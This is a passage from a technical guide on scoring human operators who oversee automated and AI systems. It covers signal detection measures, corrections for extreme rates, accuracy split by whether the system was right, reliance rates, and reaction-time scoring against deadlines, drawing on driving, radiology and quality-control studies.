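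Separating sensitivity from response bias is useful because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so magnifying glasses would not help much. They also describe how radiologists in the 1940s worried that colleagues read the same X-ray differently. This was partly because they used different criteria, and radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a lenient threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a strict one.

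A low d′ can result from the operator, the display or the particular set of errors being tested. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which also treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the operator can notice them and tell them apart. If the interface does not play the heart recording, for example, every physician will have a d′ near zero. To find the cause of a low d′, a tester has to vary one of these three factors and hold the others fixed.

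### How the criterion moves

In *Beyond Accuracy*, where language models acted as the overseers, the criterion shifted substantially while sensitivity hardly changed. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps the recommending system had supposedly taken, and the researchers varied how thorough the account sounded. The overseers' pooled accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most elaborate one. Accuracy alone doesn't show that this happened because they rejected more correct recommendations, rather than because they missed more errors. Their false-rejection rate rose from 39% to 60%, and the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. They caught at least 99% of errors throughout, and d′ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7.

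The pooled numbers average over large differences between models. One model's false-rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%, while another's rose from 22% to 30%. The experiment had no human participants, so it is better evidence for scoring overseers this way than for how a human operator would react to a long explanation.

An operator's criterion can also change without affecting accuracy. If two operators with a d′ of 2 each check 100 faulty and 100 correct outputs, the one with a criterion of 0.5 misses 31 errors and rejects 7 correct outputs, while the one with a criterion of −0.5 misses 7 and rejects 31. Both are right 81% of the time, but their mistakes would cause very different problems in a hospital.

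*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares how two styles of AI assistance affect the mistakes analysts make. A recommendation-driven system tells an analyst what to conclude, for instance that two items match. A hypothesis-driven system helps the analyst weigh the evidence for possible conclusions without recommending one. According to the paper, recommendations change how much evidence analysts consider sufficient, and therefore which mistakes they make. Analysts with hypothesis-driven assistance require about as much evidence as those without AI.

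The criterion in that paper applies to judging whether the items match, not whether the AI is wrong. The two judgments are connected because an analyst who needs less evidence for a match whenever the AI declares one will also be less likely to reject the AI's false matches. To detect such a shift, a tester needs to measure both the operators' criterion and their accuracy without the AI. The same unassisted session can provide both.

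Neither d′ nor c takes account of what mistakes cost. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to find the criterion that gives the best expected result. It depends on how common the errors are, on the operator's sensitivity and on the costs and benefits of the outcomes. In the terms used here, if a missed error costs *k* times as much as a false rejection and correct decisions cost nothing, the best criterion is

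c = ln[(1 − *e*) / (*e* × *k*)] / d′,

where *e* is the error prevalence and ln the natural logarithm. With 5% errors and equal costs, (1 − *e*)/*e* is 19, ln 19 is 2.94, and the best criterion for someone with B's sensitivity is 2.94 / 2.00 = 1.47. This is how the last column of the table above comes about. B's own criterion of 0.75 is the right one if a missed error is about four times as bad as a false rejection, which seems a modest weight for a missed heart murmur. It would be unfair to call B too cautious, or not cautious enough, without first agreeing on *k*.

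*Beyond Accuracy* makes a similar calculation for its overseers. Across 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, the most detailed accounts would prevent about 7 missed errors but add about 105 false rejections. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

A criterion measured in a test may not carry over to ordinary work, because the best criterion depends on how common errors are. By the same formula, if half of the test outputs are faulty and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct output, the best criterion is 0, compared with 1.47 when 5% are faulty. An operator who adapts sensibly to the test will therefore reject outputs much more readily than they would on the job. In theory the error rate does not affect sensitivity, so d′ should carry over better than the catch rate, but only if operators search equally hard when errors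 are rare.

### The operator who never looked

Operator A's d′ cannot be calculated directly, because both of A's rates are zero and z(0%) is minus infinity. The same happens with perfect scores, because z(100%) is plus infinity.

A common solution, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of outputs, separately for faulty and correct outputs. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, Hautus (1995) compared it with a rule that replaces only the extreme rates, simulating 10,000 experiments for each combination of sensitivity, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear rule usually gave less biased estimates, and when it erred, it always underestimated sensitivity.

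For Operator A it is not safe. The corrected catch rate is 0.5/51, or 0.98%, and the corrected false-rejection rate is 0.5/951, or 0.053%. Then

d′ = z(0.98%) − z(0.053%) = −2.33 − (−3.28) = 0.94.

A read none of the answers but appears to have a moderate ability to tell right from wrong. This score comes entirely from the difference in size between the two classes. The formula adds half a rejection to each class, which is a much larger share of 51 outputs than of 951, so A appears to have rejected faulty outputs at a higher rate. Hautus's simulations could not have revealed this because they varied the number of trials, the sensitivity and the criterion, but not the relative size of the classes. Replacing only the extreme rates gives A a d′ of 0.95, so it does not solve the problem either.

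The effect gets worse as errors get rarer. With 10 errors among 1,000 outputs, someone who approves everything receives a d′ of 1.60. Someone who rejects everything in the original example receives −0.94, as if they could recognise errors and preferred to approve them. Oversight tests are especially prone to this problem because realistic tests contain few errors and testers hope to detect people who approve everything.

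Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers take d′ to be 0 when both rates are 0% or both are 100%. This convention does not cover an operator who rejected only one output, a correct one, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. The log-linear rule gives that operator a d′ of 0.62.

A more general remedy is to scale the two classes to the same number of trials before adding anything. OpenWetWare, a wiki for laboratory methods, suggests this but gives little justification. Scaling the larger class down to the size of the smaller one seems more cautious than scaling up, which would exaggerate perfect scores. B's 38 rejections out of 950 become 2 out of 50, and the tester then adds 0.5 and 1 as before.

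| | Log-linear rule | Classes scaled to 50 first |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything (Operator A) | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Rejects one correct output and no errors | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| Operator B | 1.99 | 1.90 |

The scaling lowers B's score slightly and removes nearly all of the spurious skill. The tester should calculate confidence intervals from the original counts, because scaling does not change the amount of evidence. Printing the counts next to every d′ also helps, since a reader who sees "0 of 50 errors caught" will not be misled by the decimal beside it.

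It is better to have operators rate each output from 1 (certainly correct) to 6 (certainly wrong) instead of answering yes or no, because this avoids most corrections. Hautus also recommends ratings for this reason. The tester can then calculate a catch rate and a false-rejection rate for every possible cut-off and plot one against the other to get the ROC curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones and 1 for someone who separates them perfectly. An operator who gives every output the same rating gets exactly 0.5, whatever the proportion of wrong outputs. Ratings take operators slightly longer than yes-or-no answers, and they are less natural where the job offers only an "approve" and a "reject" button.

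### What the framework takes for granted

The formulas hold only if the bell curves of suspicion for correct and faulty outputs have the same width. That is doubtful in oversight, because a system's errors may range from the absurd to the nearly invisible while its correct outputs look much alike. Suppose the curve for faulty outputs is centred 2 standard deviations above the curve for correct outputs and is 1.5 times as wide. An operator who rejects all outputs more than 0.5 standard deviations above the centre of the correct curve gets a d′ of 1.5. If the same operator is more cautious and rejects only those more than 2 standard deviations above it, d′ rises to 2.0, although their ability to tell faulty outputs from correct ones has not changed.

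According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a tester cannot tell from yes/no answers alone whether the widths are equal. Ratings make this possible to check, which is another reason to use them. With only yes/no answers, small differences in d′ between groups with very different criteria deserve little weight.

Scoring also requires someone to decide which outputs are faulty. For a heart recording, an ultrasound scan can show whether the output was right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the theory to unfair outputs and stress that the tester must then choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a bank's software approves 60% of loan applicants from one district and 45% from another. If fairness means equal approval rates, some of the refusals in the second district are errors. If it means that applicants who would repay have an equal chance of a loan wherever they live, the same refusals may be correct.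 In that case, an operator who overturns ten of them has caught ten errors by the first standard but made ten false rejections by the second. A standard for groups also doesn't identify which refusals were wrong, so the operator may need to judge batches of decisions instead of single ones.

An operator can also reject a wrong output for a reason unrelated to the error. A physician might reject a wrong "normal" label because the recording is noisy, without having heard the murmur. This would be scored as a caught error, but in the clinic the physician might make a cleaner recording, see the same label again and accept it. A general tendency to reject would raise the false-rejection rate, which is used to calculate d′, but accidental catches like this one may not raise it.

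*Beyond Accuracy* deals with this by counting "right-reason hits", in which the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation violated. These made up 98% of the catches. The check mattered because some of these overseers rejected so many recommendations that they would have caught many errors by accident. Human operators can similarly identify the fault by marking the faulty passage or choosing from a list. If B caught 30 errors but identified the fault in only 24, the tester can report a catch rate of 60% and a right-reason catch rate of 48%.

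The reasons overseers give can also help explain false rejections. When the reviews in *Beyond Accuracy* did not name the restaurant they described, about 60% of false rejections cited the missing name. Adding the name to each review eliminated this complaint and cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. The overseers did not need retraining, and neither d′ nor c alone would have shown that the missing names were a problem.

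### Totals that hide opposite changes

Overall accuracy is just as unreliable for judging whether a tool helps operators. As in the nursing experiment, it can hide worse performance on cases the system gets wrong if the tool improves performance on the cases it gets right.

In an invented example, raters are right 64.5% of the time without a tool and 64.1% with it, so the tool appears to have almost no effect. The system they check is right on 70% of the items, and the next table shows the raters' scores separately for the items it got right and the items it got wrong.

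| | Share of items | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 70% | 75% | 83% |
| System wrong | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| All items | 100% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

With the tool, raters' accuracy rises by 8 percentage points where the system is right and falls by 20 where it is wrong. Since the system is right more than twice as often as it is wrong, the two changes almost cancel out in the total, which is 0.70 × 83 + 0.30 × 20 = 64.1% with the tool. The total does not show that the tool halves raters' accuracy on the system's errors, which matters most to an organisation that employs them to catch those errors. If a study reports only the totals and the scores on the system's errors, a reader can calculate the scores on the system's correct outputs from the same formula, provided that the judgements were spread over the items in the same proportions in both conditions.

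The tester can attribute a fall like this to the tool only if they randomly assigned raters to the two conditions, since the groups might otherwise differ in skill.

Even a real improvement in overall accuracy may reflect little improvement in catching errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was least confident, and showed participants the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Those totals alone would suggest that people with this help were slightly more accurate than the model and could usefully check it.

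The improvement was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second improvement was not statistically significant. Weighted by the share of questions in each group, the two account for the whole gain: 0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 9.9 points. Two-thirds of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. This is a good result for a team that has to answer difficult questions, but it is weak evidence that the tool helps people catch errors.

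On the study's wider set of questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even someone who always chose correctly between their answers would have scored only 77.8%. A tester who finds that operators add little accuracy should check how much improvement was possible.

Assistance can affect one side of the split and not the other, depending on its form. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. When another AI showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, it helped on the sentences it had judged correctly and did no harm on those it had misjudged. This held for the sentences about which it was least confident,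 which are the ones it would make sense to send to a person.

As the raters improved with practice, however, the evidence alone stopped helping, and the versions that gave a verdict became harmful. A tool that passes a test with newcomers may therefore fail with the same people later. Repeating the split score takes little work once the ground truth exists, since the tester only has to sort the judgements by whether the system was right.

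When the operator sees the system's answer and each question has two possible answers, accuracy on the system's errors equals the catch rate. With more possible answers, accuracy is a stricter measure, because the operator has to find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. Unassisted raters never see the system's answer, and their accuracy on the questions the system got wrong is the baseline for the catch rate.

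### What agreement and reliance rates add

The agreement rate is the share of the system's outputs that the operator accepts. It is easy to measure because it requires no ground truth. Override rates in live logs give the same information, since they measure the share the operator rejects. Operator A's agreement rate is 100% and Operator B's is 93.2%. As the VioGén example showed, the agreement rate does not measure whether operators reject the right outputs.

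If an operator agrees with the system more often than the system is correct, the operator must be missing errors. A low agreement rate is harder to interpret, because the operator may be catching many errors or rejecting many correct outputs.

Reliance rates give more detail by distinguishing ignoring good advice from following bad advice. The tester asks operators for their own answer, shows them the system's answer and lets them change their mind. Only cases in which the two answers disagree count. One rate is how often people who were wrong switch to the system's correct answer, and the other is how often people who were right keep their answer when the system is wrong. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to measure reliance along these two dimensions.

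Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated both rates for ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

The 80% could easily pass for an excellent catch rate. But these people also rejected the AI's correct advice 66% of the time, and z(80%) − z(66%) gives a d′ of only 0.43. They mostly kept their first answer, whoever was right. (Berger and colleagues use the word "hit" for following correct advice, so the sign of their response bias is the opposite of c here. Anyone comparing published figures has to check what each study counts as a hit.)

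The 80% also leaves out every case in which the person initially made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and people's first answers differed from its wrong answer in only 13% of all cases. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, people rejected a wrong answer in about 0.13 × 0.80 = 10% of all cases, which gives a catch rate of roughly 45%. The same calculation gives a false-rejection rate of about 18%. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages over very different tasks, and because the researchers had to infer people's first answers from a separate group for some datasets. They still show that a reliance rate can differ greatly from a catch rate.

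Reliance rates are therefore most useful for explaining a catch rate that the tester has already measured. If operators miss errors because they abandon their own correct answers, the cause may be how the system presents its advice. Operators who would have made the same mistakes unaided may need training or more information, and changing the display is unlikely to help them much.

Berger and colleagues also compared direct advice from the AI with an arrangement in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. Across the ten datasets, overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher with the tiebreaker. When the AI was wrong, however, the final answer was right about 12 points less often than with direct advice. The tiebreakers tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, and when the first person disagreed with a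 wrong AI answer, they rejected that answer only 47% of the time. The gains when the AI was right outweighed these losses because it was right in 77% of cases. A clinic that cared equally about all mistakes would choose the tiebreaker, while one that employed people mainly to catch the AI's errors might reasonably keep direct advice.

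## Scoring reaction time when the operator has a deadline

A catch rate includes every failure the operator caught, however long the response took. That may be reasonable for a stack of heart recordings, but a driver has to take the wheel in time to prevent a crash. When the operator has a deadline, the tester has to measure reaction time and compare it with the time budget.

### What to time and when to start the clock

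Suppose a car is driving itself while the driver reads, and it sounds an alarm because a broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead. The driver looks up (first glance), takes the wheel (first action), steers into the free lane (correct action) and steadies the car (recovery). A tester can time any of these. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists similar measures and reports that researchers most often use take-over time, which ends when the driver intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a button.

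The earlier points help locate a delay, but they don't show much about whether the driver prevented the harm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. The review therefore measures reaction time up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. But steering into the lorry would also meet this definition. A test of oversight should use the time to the first correct action as its main score, and the other times to diagnose delays.

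The clock should start at the first visible sign of the failure, which may come before the alarm. Zhang and colleagues excluded one experiment because the obstacle was visible three seconds before the car asked the driver to take over. A driver who braked one second after the request might have taken four seconds to react, and timing from the request would give a negative reaction time to anyone who braked before it. Many failures trigger no alarm, so the tester has to go through the recording and find the earliest moment when an attentive person could have seen the fault. If the tester sets that moment too late, the measured reaction times will be too short.

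### Two operators with five seconds

The time budget and the reaction time must start at the same moment. Suppose two operators each face ten failures and have five seconds to prevent harm from each.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Reaction times | seven of 3 s, two of 7.5 s | four, all under 5 s |
| Mean reaction time | 4.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Failures caught in time | 7 (70%) | 4 (40%) |

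B's average reaction time is shorter only because B's six misses have no reaction time and are left out of the average. A's two late catches raise A's average, although B did worse on the same kind of failure by never responding. The share of failures caught in time ranks the operators correctly. A's catch rate of 90% overstates how much harm A prevents, because it includes the late catches. With only ten failures each, the difference between the operators could still be luck. Two equally good operators would differ by three or more timely catches about one time in four.

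Reaction time therefore validly measures oversight only when compared with a budget. In the insulin example, a doctor who takes ten minutes could be in time for one patient but too late for another. When budgets differ between failures, the tester can subtract each reaction time from the budget for that failure and report the margin. A late reaction can still reduce harm. For example, a driver who brakes too late to avoid the lorry may hit it at a lower speed. In such cases the tester should also score the severity of the outcome.

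### Treating misses as censored observations

Testers sometimes give every miss a reaction time equal to the deadline. With 5 seconds for each miss, A's mean becomes 4.1 seconds and B's 4.0, so B still looks slightly faster. If the tester instead observes each trial for 10 seconds and enters 10 seconds for each miss, the means are 4.6 and 7.0, so the ranking depends on a value the tester chose rather than measured.

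A better approach is to record only what the tester knows. If B has not responded when the observation ends, B's reaction time for that failure is longer than 10 seconds and may be infinite. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as they do when a patient in a survival study is still alive at the end of the study.

The tester then plots the share of failures still without a response against time. A's curve starts at 100% and drops to 30% at 3 seconds and 10% at 7.5 seconds. B's levels off at 60%. A's median reaction time is 3 seconds, while B's is more than 10 seconds, because B had responded to fewer than half of the failures by then. The share caught by any deadline is 100% minus the curve's value at that time, so the tester can reuse the same data if the deadline changes.

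Some trials end early for reasons unrelated to the operator. Suppose the simulator freezes at 5 seconds in one of the two trials in which A would have responded at 7.5. At 7.5 seconds, two trials are still running, and A responds in one of them. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw such curves, therefore halves the estimated share of trials without a response, from 30% to 15%. Counting the frozen trial as a miss would give 20%, and excluding it would give 11%.

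This method assumes that the trial's end is unrelated to how quickly the operator would have responded. That is probably true if the trial ends because the simulator freezes, but not if a colleague steps in because the operator looks lost. If the operator approves the faulty output, the tester should count the failure as never caught rather than as a censored observation, because the operator has finished the task and got it wrong.

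### Ten seconds to take over a car

Automated driving offers the most evidence on reaction times with a deadline, and one of the few numerical legal rules. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. When such a system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop itself, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

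These 10 seconds are the minimum time before the fallback begins, so they are not quite a time budget as defined here. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal upper limit, it needs another 9 seconds to stop. If the driver sleeps through the demand, the car should therefore come to a stop, which is dangerous on a motorway but much less so than a collision at full speed. The regulation also requires the demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but gives no figure for this.

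Ten seconds looks generous compared with the average take-over time in the main meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. But averages are a poor guide to safety here. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Reaction times have a long tail on the slow side, so the mean may be well within the budget while many drivers exceed it.

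In one study reviewed by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to react, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for reaction times, about 29% of these drivers would take longer than 5 seconds and about 1% longer than 10. A 5-second budget would therefore be too short for many of them, even though it is longer than their average time.

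This calculation is valid only if drivers would take as long with a 5-second budget as they did with the study's longer one. They would probably take less time, because people adjust to the time they have. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average take-over times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, so drivers used about two-fifths to half of the time available. In experiments that directly compared a short budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. The slowest average in the collection, almost 20 seconds, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

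A reaction time reflects how urgent the operator thinks the situation is as well as how fast they can respond. Someone who takes 6 seconds when allowed 60 may be able to respond in 2. To find out whether operators can meet a 5-second deadline, a tester has to give them a 5-second deadline.

Other conditions shift the average by similar amounts. Drivers with a device in their hands took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a request with sound than to a purely visual one, although that comparison rests on few studies. They were also 1.00 second faster on the second takeover than on the first. Averaging over many planted failures will make operators look faster than they would be at the first, unexpected failure, which may be the only one they meet in years of driving.

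Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. The drivers, the situations and the definitions of a takeover also differed, so the gap can't safely be attributed to the simulators. But it is large enough that any figure in seconds from a simulator should be checked before it is applied to the road.

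### Whether fast takeovers are good ones

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that tight time budgets tend to produce fast but poor takeovers. Drivers under pressure overreact, for instance by braking or swerving too hard. With more time, they control the car more steadily and have fewer accidents. Very long budgets bring little further improvement, and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review describes the relationship as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the time the driver needs and get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long.

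The inverted U is qualitative, so it does not identify the best number of seconds. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. This would accommodate differences between drivers better than a fixed time budget, but the eye-movement study below suggests that such predictions are hard to make.

This evidence mostly compares time budgets, so it doesn't show that quick drivers are bad ones. A short budget makes everyone faster and the task harder. Among drivers with the same budget, the quickest may well be the most alert and the best. To find out, a tester has to record how well each driver takes over as well as how quickly, for instance the hardest braking, the smallest distance to another vehicle and whether the car left its lane.

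### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

Operators can usually respond faster if they are willing to make more mistakes. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes this trade-off for choices between two options, such as whether to accept or reject a faulty output.

1. The operator begins undecided, halfway between two boundaries, one for "reject" and one for "accept".
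2. Evidence arrives moment by moment. On average it carries the operator towards "reject" at a speed called the drift rate (*v*), which is higher for obvious faults and for skilled operators. Random noise pushes the operator back and forth along the way.
3. The operator decides on reaching either boundary. The distance between the boundaries (*a*) represents caution, since a cautious operator waits for more evidence.
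4. Seeing the output and moving a hand to the button also take time. The model adds this as a constant, the non-decision time (*t*₀).

Mistakes happen when noise carries the operator to the wrong boundary, which is less likely when the boundaries are far apart. With the noise scaled to a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the chance of a correct decision is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*)),

and the mean reaction time is

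*t*₀ + (*a* / 2*v*) × (2*P* − 1).

The next table applies the model to an operator with a drift rate of 0.5, a non-decision time of 1 second and a budget of 5 seconds. Only the operator's caution changes from row to row.

| Boundary separation (*a*) | Correct, however late | Mean reaction time | Correct within 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.2 s | 62% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 2.4 s | 75% |
| 4 | 88% | 4.0 s | 66% |
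| 6 | 95% | 6.4 s | 43% |

The hastiest operator always responds in time but makes many errors, and the most cautious one usually misses the deadline despite being nearly always right. A separation of about 2.5 works best with this time budget. Telling the operator to "be as accurate as possible" would make them more cautious and could reduce the number of failures caught in time. The instructions in a timed test should therefore state the deadline and what happens if the operator misses it.

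A higher drift rate improves both speed and accuracy. If a better display doubles the drift rate to 1 while the separation stays at 4, the mean reaction time falls from 4.0 to 2.9 seconds and the share correct within 5 seconds rises from 66% to 91%. A tester who sees only that reaction times fell cannot tell this improvement from a loss of caution, but the change in accuracy usually shows which one occurred.

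Caution in this model is different from the criterion in signal detection theory, because an operator can be slow and careful without leaning towards either answer. The criterion describes which answer the operator leans towards, and its closest equivalent here is a starting point nearer to one boundary.

The model's main drawback for oversight is that estimating the three quantities for one person requires many decisions, including enough wrong ones, and most oversight tests contain few failures. Researchers also developed the model for quick judgements about a single item, whereas an operator may have to search a busy screen, consult a manual and change their mind. Using the model to think about why a reaction time changed is safer than using an estimated drift rate to certify anyone.

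### Scores that combine speed and accuracy

The inverse efficiency score combines accuracy and reaction time into one number, but it can rank operators in the wrong order when they have a deadline. It divides the mean reaction time by the share of correct responses, so a lower score is better. A scores 4.0 / 0.9 = 4.4 and B scores 2.5 / 0.4 = 6.3, which is the right order. A third operator, C, catches all ten failures but takes 5.5 seconds each time. C scores 5.5 and so ranks above B, although C is too late every time and B prevents harm from four of the ten failures.

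The rate correct score divides the number of correct responses by the total time spent responding. If the tester counts only the recorded reaction times, A makes 9 catches in 36 seconds, or 0.25 per second, and B makes 4 in 10 seconds, or 0.40 per second. B again scores higher because the misses add no time to the total. If the tester adds the full 10 seconds of observation for each miss, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.06.

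A third kind of score converts speed and accuracy into standard deviations from the group average and adds them. This gives both equal weight, which is convenient for laboratory comparisons but arbitrary for oversight. An operator's score also depends on who else took the test.

All of these scores count every second saved equally. With a deadline, cutting a reaction time from 5.5 to 4.5 seconds can prevent an accident, while cutting it from 3 to 2 may make no difference. The share of failures caught in time already combines accuracy with speed relative to the deadline, so testers rarely need another combined score. They should still report the false-rejection rate too, because an operator who presses the stop button every few seconds would catch every failure in time.

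### Where a tool saves time

A tool can speed up an operator's work without helping on the failures that matter. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), participants had 5 seconds to decide whether any of the 81 chocolate bars in a pictured mould was faulty. They first saw a simulated AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, a red box also marked where the AI had supposedly found the fault.

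Müller and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 participants each. The second used only fractures, the hardest type of fault to see, and produced these averages.

| What the AI did | Share of trials | Reaction time without boxes | Reaction time with boxes | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it | 47% | 3.2 s | 1.2 s | 33% | 2% |
| Found the fault but marked the wrong place | 10% | 3.1 s | 2.9 s | 29% | 54% |
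| Missed the fault | 10% | 3.2 s | 3.0 s | 43% | 51% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 23% | 3.7 s | 3.5 s | 3% | 2% |
| Reported a fault that was not there | 10% | 4.1 s | 3.1 s | 10% | 7% |

Over all trials, the boxes cut the mean reaction time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds and the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. Nearly all of that improvement came from faults that the AI had marked correctly. When the AI missed a fault, people were not significantly faster with the boxes, and they still overlooked about half of those faults. With the five situations weighted equally, the error rate hardly changed, from 23.5% without boxes to 23.2% with them.

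Both summaries are correct. The fall to 12.5% applies to a factory where the AI performs as it did in the experiment, with 70% of its verdicts and boxes correct. The steady 23% shows that the gain depends on that mix of correct and incorrect output, and that a less accurate system could eliminate it. Faults were unusually common in the experiment, at two moulds in three, and the participants were students.

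Misplaced boxes nearly doubled the error rate without significantly changing how long people took, so reaction times alone would not have revealed the problem. People made more errors because they searched less thoroughly. Recordings of their eye movements show that with a misplaced box, they spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without one, and used the time saved to study the box. They then tended to conclude that the mould was fine because the marked bar was fine.

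Müller and colleagues left out the 4% of trials in which participants missed the deadline. An oversight test should count those trials as failures to respond in time. People were slower without the boxes, so they probably missed the deadline more often without them, and the exclusion may have made the boxes look less helpful than they were. The researchers also replaced a participant who fell asleep. That makes sense in a study of visual search, but an employer testing night-shift operators would want to keep that result.

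### Slower responses to rarer work

An operator who has less to do may take longer to step in. In Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 204 students played air traffic controllers who had to keep aircraft apart. The automation resolved conflicts by itself for half of the students, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to them. Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six, which the students had to notice and resolve without help.

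Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed. They resolved about as many of these conflicts as the other group, and the small difference in number was not statistically significant. Whether the 12 seconds matter depends on how much time was left before the aircraft came too close, which a mean reaction time does not measure. The times also cover only the conflicts that students resolved, as in the example of Operators A and B. This probably did not cause the 12-second difference, since the two groups resolved similar shares, but it would be a serious problem if one group had left many more conflicts unresolved.

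Reaction time and accuracy also responded differently to the students' state. The students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. Across both versions, workload had no clear effect on how quickly they resolved it. A tester who recorded only reaction times would have concluded that a heavy workload did no harm. These findings are tentative because several results from the same researchers' earlier study of this task did not replicate.

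In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) varied the wait between interventions. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified cockpit display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change by the autopilot followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. People responded more slowly after longer waits, by roughly a quarter of a second over the full range, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. Correct answers took around 0.2 seconds longer than wrong ones, which suggests that some mistakes were hasty.

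An extra quarter of a second would rarely matter to an operator who has 5 seconds to respond. But Ficarella and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of trials in which people gave no answer. If those trials count as failures, the share of correct answers falls from 90% to about 81%. If people missed more trials after long waits, the true effect of waiting is also larger than the estimate. Waiting a minute and a half in a laboratory is also milder than what a pilot experiences on a long flight.

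The researchers also tested whether eye movements could predict a slow response. People looked around less after long waits, making fewer and longer fixations. A statistical classifier used such signs from the seconds before a change to predict whether the response would be fast or slow. It was right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that attention drifts before a slow response, but the predictions are far too inaccurate for deciding when to alert an operator or how much time to give them.

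### Ranking individual operators by speed

A reaction-time test can reveal a difference between two interfaces and still be too unreliable to choose between two people. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) gave volunteers seven classic laboratory tasks on two occasions. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word. Nearly everyone is slower when the word and the ink colour conflict, an effect psychologists have replicated many times. Yet across the seven tasks, the reliability of individual scores ranged from 0 to 0.82, where 1 means perfectly repeatable, and it was low for most tasks.

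An effect is easy to demonstrate when it is about the same size in everybody. If a new display slows every operator by between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, a small experiment will detect the slowing. But the operators differ so little in how much they slow down that random variation between trials will determine their ranking, which makes the test bad for comparing people even though it is good for comparing displays.

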